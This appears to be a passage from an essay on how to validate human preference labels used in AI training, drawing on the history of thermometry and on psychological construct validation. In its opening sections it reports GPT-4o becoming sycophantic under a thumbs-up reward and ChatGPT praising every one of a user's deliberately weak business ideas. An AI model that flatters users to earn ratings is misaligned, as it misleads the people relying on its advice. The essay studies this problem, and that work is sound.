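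User feedback misled OpenAI twice while it was developing an update to ChatGPT. During training, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, it tested the update with a small number of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

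OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its own mistake, which makes its account more credible. But it reported no experiment that removed the ratings and kept everything else the same, and it said only that they had "likely" amplified the problem. Other changes, such as how the model used its memory of past conversations, may also have contributed. Users' reactions still had some use, because they were among the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days before it acted.

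The experts and the users disagreed here, as the experts and crowdworkers did in SummEval, but this time OpenAI later decided that the experts had been right. Some of the disagreement may arise because a user who asks about their own quarrel enjoys being told that they were right, while a tester has less to gain from the compliment. Chandna and colleagues also warn against treating users' ratings and hired raters' labels as the same thing. But participants in two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the flattering reply even though they only imagined being the person in the conflict.

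### Whether the standards are paternalistic

A researcher who counts a thumbs-up as a mistake is claiming to know better than the user. That claim is easy to defend when an answer key shows that a program doesn't work, but harder when the standard is a Reddit vote, which also consists of people's judgements, made after hearing one side of a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues checked some of the Reddit verdicts against those of paid crowdworkers, but acknowledge that their results probably reflect American norms.

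Sharma and colleagues try to avoid the problem by using each person's own values as the standard. They say people must discover these values for themselves, and that deferring to someone else isn't necessarily bad. They also accept that the high ratings might reflect a lasting wish to hand over some decisions. A user who, after thinking it over, wants Claude to write difficult messages isn't acting against their values, but the classifier might still flag the conversation.

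Some users disagree with researchers about flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed about 3,600 Reddit posts and 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. They found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often looked for affirmation on purpose, as a form of support. They therefore argue against removing flattery entirely. But other users complained about it without being asked by a researcher. One had given ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas and found that it supported every one.

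That user wanted what the woman with the bakery plan needed, and had the same reason to want it. So the objection is strong against the claim that flattery is always bad for people, but it doesn't show that every flattering label is correct. It is strongest when only the researcher thinks a mistake happened, and weakest when the user would agree, as with a failed program or a regretted message.

### When an AI system does the judging

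*Who's in Charge?* used a version of Claude to classify which conversations were potentially disempowering. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". A one-level disagreement between "mild" and "moderate" also changes whether a conversation is flagged.

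Random mistakes by the classifier would mostly make the flagged and unflagged conversations look more alike, so they can't easily explain why the flagged ones had higher ratings. A consistent mistake could explain it. For example, if the classifier tends to flag warm, emphatic language even when it does no harm, the flagged conversations would have more thumbs-up ratings because users tend to like warmth, even if none of the conversations had disempowered anyone. To rule this out, someone would have to compare equally warm conversations that differ in whether Claude told the user the truth.

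The human ratings used to check the classifier are also labels and have no answer key, so the study compares one set of judgements with another. The comparison is still useful because the users and the classifier were judging different things and are unlikely to share all their mistakes. But it provides less direct evidence than a program failing its tests.

### What follows for labels that nobody can check

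Error rates on checkable tasks are weak evidence of error rates elsewhere. If a developer can check 30 per cent of the labels in a dataset and finds that a fifth of those are wrong, the known errors make up 6 per cent of all the labels. The unchecked labels could all be right or all be wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 6 to 76 per cent. To narrow that range, the developer has to assume something about how checkable and uncheckable tasks compare.

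It isn't clear whether labels that can be checked against outside evidence should have more errors than labels that can't. Raters can run a program but have no similar test for a condolence letter, so they might judge the letter less accurately. But a person asked which of two jokes they find funnier has better evidence than anyone else. Researchers also didn't pick their cases at random. Wen and colleagues used hard questions with short time limits, and Cheng and colleagues used conflicts in which GPT-4o had sided with the person the forum voted against. Like economists' comparisons of promised and real payments, these studies show that certain errors happen, but not how common they are in an ordinary dataset.

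The direction of the errors is a better guide to unchecked labels than the error rate. Raters approved wrong answers that were well argued, and participants gave high marks to approval that the forum thought was undeserved. The standards were very different, but in both cases answers got better labels than they deserved because they were convincing or pleasant. A developer could reasonably suspect the same error in unchecked labels when one answer is more convincing or pleasant than the other. This is still an assumption, like assuming that Priya's liking for length misleads her about letters because it misleads her about code.

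If the assumption holds, labels that go against the suspected bias deserve more trust than labels that go along with it. Suppose one answer in a pair is flattering and the other is blunt, and each is equally likely to be better. Suppose also that raters choose the flattering answer 80 per cent of the time when it is better and 60 per cent of the time when it is worse. When they choose the flattering answer, the chance that it is better is about 57 per cent (0.8/(0.8 + 0.6)). When they choose the blunt answer, the chance that it is better is about 67 per cent (0.4/(0.4 + 0.2)). The 80 and 60 per cent rates are invented, and a developer would need some pairs for which the better answer was already known to measure the real ones.

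## Building a standard from several imperfect measures

A developer who wants to know how often flattery misleads raters needs some pairs for which the better answer is already known. Physicists once had the same difficulty with temperature. To check a thermometer, they needed to know the temperature, which they could not measure accurately without a thermometer. The philosopher Hasok Chang traced how they solved this problem in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. His history is the best argument that measurement can begin without an independent standard.

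### Thermometers that disagreed

In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that every workman marked thermometers by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another" (quoted in *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on Chang's book). Makers later used the freezing and boiling points of water as fixed points and divided the scale between them into equal steps. Thermometers with different liquids then agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but not in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26.

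Equal steps are correct only if the liquid expands evenly as it warms. Testing that requires plotting the liquid's volume against the true temperature, which can't be known without a trustworthy thermometer. A theory of heat might predict how liquids expand, but physicists needed a thermometer to test the theory.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to test thermometers without relying on one already known to be accurate. He mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and calculated the mixture's temperature. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees on his scale, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2. He concluded that mercury was the right liquid for thermometers. But his calculation assumed that the same amount of heat always warms water by the same number of degrees. John Dalton rejected that assumption, and they had no agreed thermometer with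 which to test it.

In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other, a condition known as comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer read 354 if made of ordinary glass and 360.5 if made of crystal. Regnault's air thermometers, filled with air at different densities, stayed within 0.3 degrees of one another up to about 340 degrees, so he chose air. He still used a mercury thermometer in the apparatus to correct for air in the connecting tubes, but there was so little of this air that mercury's errors hardly affected the result.

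Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that Regnault hadn't proved the air thermometer correct. If air expands unevenly, all air thermometers are wrong in the same way and still agree. Comparability has the same weakness as agreement between raters. But Regnault deliberately varied a factor that might have distorted the readings, the density of the air. A developer who only adds more raters of the same kind is running a less demanding test.

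The test can also be inconclusive. According to NYU's notes, Chang considers what would have happened if several types of thermometer had each passed the test but disagreed with one another. This is roughly what happened with SummEval's two panels, the crowdworkers and the experts.

### Correcting a standard with its own results

Chang calls his broader answer epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to investigate, and use what they learn to correct it. In the HPS Podcast episode *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, he said that the first standard of temperature was human skin. People trusted early thermoscopes, unnumbered glass tubes in which a liquid rose and fell, because the liquid's movement matched their own sense of hot and cold.

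People then trusted the thermoscope over their sense of touch when the two disagreed. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in the same bucket of lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. The thermoscope gives a single reading for the bucket.

A problem Daniel Fahrenheit faced shows how a poor starting point can lead to a good result. He wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the vessel warmed or cooled the mixture. To avoid this, he would have had to bring the vessel to the mixture's temperature first, which was what he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, bringing the vessel to that temperature, and repeating. Suppose the right answer is 60 degrees and the vessel contributes a fifth of the result.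 A vessel at 50 degrees gives a reading of 58. A vessel at 58 gives 59.6, and the next round gives 59.92.

Developers have done something similar with preferences, as when OpenAI replaced ROUGE with raters' comparisons and then corrected for the raters' liking for length.

In Fahrenheit's case, though, each round removes four fifths of the remaining error, and anyone can work out why. But nobody knows whether each correction to preference labels removes error or exchanges one bias for another. Chang thinks scientists have to judge progress by virtues such as consistency and precision, because they can't observe how close they are to the truth. He accepts that iteration sometimes reaches a dead end and scientists must then start again from somewhere else. Some critics reply that a stable result isn't enough if it may be false. This is a serious worry for preference labels, because a chatbot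 that always flatters people might get very stable ratings.

### Validating a test that has no criterion

Psychologists normally validate a test against a criterion. They can check a pilot aptitude test, for example, by comparing its scores with how well the same people later fly. No such criterion exists for anxiety or intelligence, so Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed construct validation. A researcher sets out what else should be true if the test measures the intended thing, including what its scores should and shouldn't correlate with, then checks these predictions. Cronbach and Meehl called this web of expected relationships a nomological network.

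The Satisfaction with Life Scale, a questionnaire from 1985, went through such checks. A single underlying factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in people's answers to its five items. Its scores correlated strongly with other measures of how people judge their lives, and less strongly with measures of self-esteem. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, the scores correlated at 0.43 with ratings from a long interview. The interviewers' ratings could also have been wrong, but probably not in all the same ways as the questionnaire scores.

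Two questionnaires may also agree for reasons unrelated to the trait, for example because some people tick high numbers on everything. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, dealt with this by measuring at least two traits by at least two methods. Different measures of one trait should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant validity).

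### Helpfulness and flattery, now and a week later

Suppose a developer shows users pairs of answers to their requests for advice. The users immediately choose which answer is more helpful and which is more flattering. A week later, they rate how much each answer helped and how flattering it was. Each answer then has four scores, and the developer can calculate the correlation between any two across all the answers. The correlations below are invented.

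| Measures compared | Pattern that supports the labels | Pattern that condemns them |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness now and helpfulness later | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Flattery now and flattery later | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness now and flattery now | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness later and flattery later | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Helpfulness now and flattery later | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Flattery now and helpfulness later | 0.10 | 0.05 |

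In the first pattern, users' immediate choices of the more helpful answer predict their judgments a week later fairly well and are only weakly related to flattery. In the second, the immediate choices barely predict which answers users later find helpful but predict quite well which ones they later find flattering, so a reward model trained on those choices would learn to flatter.

The week's delay can't fully explain the 0.15 correlation between the two measures of helpfulness, because the two measures of flattery still correlate at 0.60. Unreliable ratings could explain it, so the full table also includes each measure's reliability. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* notes that the reliabilities should be the highest values in the table. If both measures of helpfulness have a reliability of 0.80, they could still correlate at up to 0.80 despite the noise.

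The supporting pattern is weaker evidence than it looks if people learn nothing during the week. The woman with the bakery plan would choose the warm review and, still not knowing about the rent a week later, say it had helped. Her second answer would be much more informative if an accountant had checked her plan in the meantime. Thermometers had an advantage because heat affects liquids, gases and metals in different ways, while most measures of what someone wants depend on that person's beliefs.

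### Assuming what one behaviour means

The table can show that a measure is bad, but it can't estimate what an answer was worth from a user's clicks and replies. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) tried to make such an estimate for Twitter notifications. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each notification and assumed they knew what one behaviour, the anchor, revealed about it. Their anchor was pressing the "See less often" button, which they assumed nobody does on a notification they value.

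An assumption about one behaviour can help developers interpret another. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a chatbot has a button marked "This wasted my time". The developer assumes that people press it only after worthless answers, that half of all answers are valuable, and that people who get a worthless answer are equally likely to return the next day whether or not they press the button. The developer finds that people return after 50 per cent of all answers but after only 35 per cent of those that got the button. Under these assumptions, people return after 35 per cent of all worthless answers, so they must return after 65 per cent of valuable ones to make the average 50. If someone comes back, the chance that the answer was valuable is therefore 65 per cent.

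Now suppose people press the button only after blunt answers that they needed to hear. The data are the same, but the 35 per cent is now the chance that an answer was valuable if the person came back. A wrong anchor can therefore reverse what every other behaviour appears to mean, and the error may not be detectable from the data.

Milli and colleagues knew that anchors can mislead. People pressed Twitter's Favorite button to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation, as well as to show that they valued it. Their model also needed further assumptions. To estimate one missing quantity, they compared notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by an algorithm, and assumed that none of the random ones had value and half of the chosen ones did. They call this a rough method that needs care.

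They also had to specify which behaviours affect one another. At first, they left out that people often open a notification before deciding they want to see fewer like it. The table gives the model's estimate of the chance that a user valued a notification, given each behaviour. With no information about behaviour, the estimate is 50 per cent.

| What the user did | Leaving out that connection | Including it |
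|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification in the app | 32% | 65% |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 44% | 69% |
| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |

In the first version of the model, watching a video counts as strong evidence that the user did *not* value the notification. Milli and colleagues rejected that version because it contradicted their expectations, and the second version matched them. This is a reasonable use of construct validation, but it makes the final figures poor evidence that watching a video suggests the user valued the notification, since the researchers would have kept revising a model that implied otherwise.

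They describe validation as a continuing process and list other evidence that would help. One kind concerns what people are thinking as they answer. Students might do well on a reading test by always picking the longest answer, and a researcher could discover this by asking them to think aloud. The same method might expose raters who choose responses by their length. Another kind concerns consequences, such as whether more users complain or leave once the platform starts to optimise the new measure.

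### Finding the source of a bad label

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey and colleagues present these ideas for people who run labelling projects. They reviewed 132 publications from 1972 to 2026 and interviewed ten people who had worked on such projects. They distinguish five sources of problems, which call for different remedies. The examples here use the condolence letters.

| Source | Example | Suggested remedy |
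|---|---|---|
| Error: the rater didn't follow the instructions | Told to ignore length, the rater picks the longer letter | Retrain the rater, give feedback or remove them |
| Ambiguity: the instructions leave the answer open | "Better" could mean kinder or more concise | Rewrite the instructions |
| Impossibility: the material lacks the information needed | The prompt doesn't say how close the colleagues are | Prepare the material differently or drop it |
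| Subjectivity: the label depends on the rater's values or beliefs | One rater finds the offer of help intrusive | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Identity: the wrong kind of rater gave the label | A chatbot made the choice | Remove the rater |

Identity, meaning whether a person or a chatbot produced the label, is the least familiar of the five. If the aim is to learn what people prefer, a chatbot's label is wrong even when a person would have chosen the same option.

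The framework's remedy for subjectivity, more detailed instructions, works badly for preference labels. If a company wants to know what its users like, more detailed instructions will teach raters to report what the company likes. But the framework is useful against the common mistake of treating all low agreement as error. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers made this mistake and refused to pay large numbers of raters, though withholding pay does not make an unclear question clearer.

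To find the source, they recommend asking the same rater again and adding an option for items that nobody could label. The option should help distinguish those items from ambiguous ones. Asking again is less decisive, because a rater can misread the instructions the same way every time.

Few projects make such checks. Harvey and colleagues report that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in computational linguistics measured whether raters repeat their own labels. Eight of the ten interviewees had looked through some labels to see whether they seemed right, but such reviews usually go unpublished. None reported a discriminant check. Convergent checks are difficult because datasets that supposedly label the same concept often define it differently or not at all. The interviewees were all researchers in North America, so practices at commercial vendors may differ.

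### Whether good correlations are enough

In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) think construct validation is defensible in theory and liken its logic to Chang's. But they criticize how it is practiced, arguing that researchers who measure well-being rely on correlations and avoid asking what well-being is.

Two measures of well-being could both correlate with money, relationships, health and work, but one more strongly with relationships and the other more strongly with money. Either could pass as valid, because nearly everything correlates with well-being and common sense supports almost any pattern. Real measures differ in a similar way. People's judgments of their lives as a whole follow material prosperity more closely, while their reports of their feelings are more closely related to things like being treated with respect and having friends to count on.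 Some researchers have preferred life judgments because they respond more to circumstances such as income. But if well-being consists of feeling good, it may really be less connected with income than life judgments are.

Their other example is PANAS, a popular mood questionnaire. Its designers began with a long list of English mood words and used statistics to shorten it to twenty. The final list includes "alert" and "attentive" but leaves out joy, sadness and anxiety, which seem far more important to whether someone is happy.

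This objection also applies to the invented table. The second pattern is evidence against the labels only if helpfulness and flattery are different things. Suppose praise keeps most people working on a difficult plan. Helpful answers would then often be flattering, and a correlation of 0.70 between the two might be correct. The developer needs an account of what makes advice helpful before treating the correlations as evidence.

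Alexandrova and Haybron propose that researchers also defend a measure's "normative validity", meaning that it reflects what makes the thing worth measuring. They know that philosophers disagree about well-being and that psychologists don't want to become philosophers, so they ask for little more than a short discussion in each validation paper. They say it should at least count against a measure if no theory of well-being treats what it measures as important. That would rule out few measures, but it would force a developer to say whether a rating given after a week stands for informed preference, welfare or something else.

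In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains instead that few researchers run the quantitative tests Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Both complaints can be true, since a researcher can neglect the theory and also test it too little.

### Whether wants form a single quantity

Regnault took for granted that a bucket of water has only one temperature at a time. Chang calls this the principle of single value and says that neither logic nor experience can justify it. It is hard to imagine giving up the principle for temperature, but it is much less secure for preferences. Unlike two thermometers that disagree about the same bucket, two conflicting labels can both be right if the rater formed a new preference each time.

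The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes a more general doubt from Joel Michell, who accuses psychologists of assuming that mental attributes are quantities without seriously testing whether they are. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that psychology's statistical models do test this. A model starts with the hypothesis that an attribute such as ability is a quantity, and the hypothesis gains some indirect support if the model's predictions match people's answers.

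Preference labels allow the same kind of test. A developer can have raters compare three answers to the same prompt, A, B and C, in every pairing. If "better" is a single quantity of the sort the Bradley-Terry formula describes, the odds that raters prefer A to C must equal the odds that they prefer A to B multiplied by the odds that they prefer B to C. If the odds don't multiply this way, that is good evidence against a single scale of that kind. If they do, the choices behave like one quantity, but the test doesn't identify that quantity, because raters who respond only to length could also pass.

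Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that some concepts, such as poverty, have too many aspects to measure on one scale. They would use several measures and choose among them according to the purpose. Chang similarly told psychiatrists who worried about their changing diagnostic categories that there may be several good ways to classify the same subject, and that a stable scheme has some value even if it isn't the best possible one.

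A developer could follow this advice by scoring condolence letters separately for kindness, accuracy and length. This would keep information that a single label loses, and each scale would be easier to validate than a judgment of which letter is "better". But training usually requires one reward per letter, so someone still has to decide how much kindness is worth a loss of accuracy, and none of the separate scales measures that.
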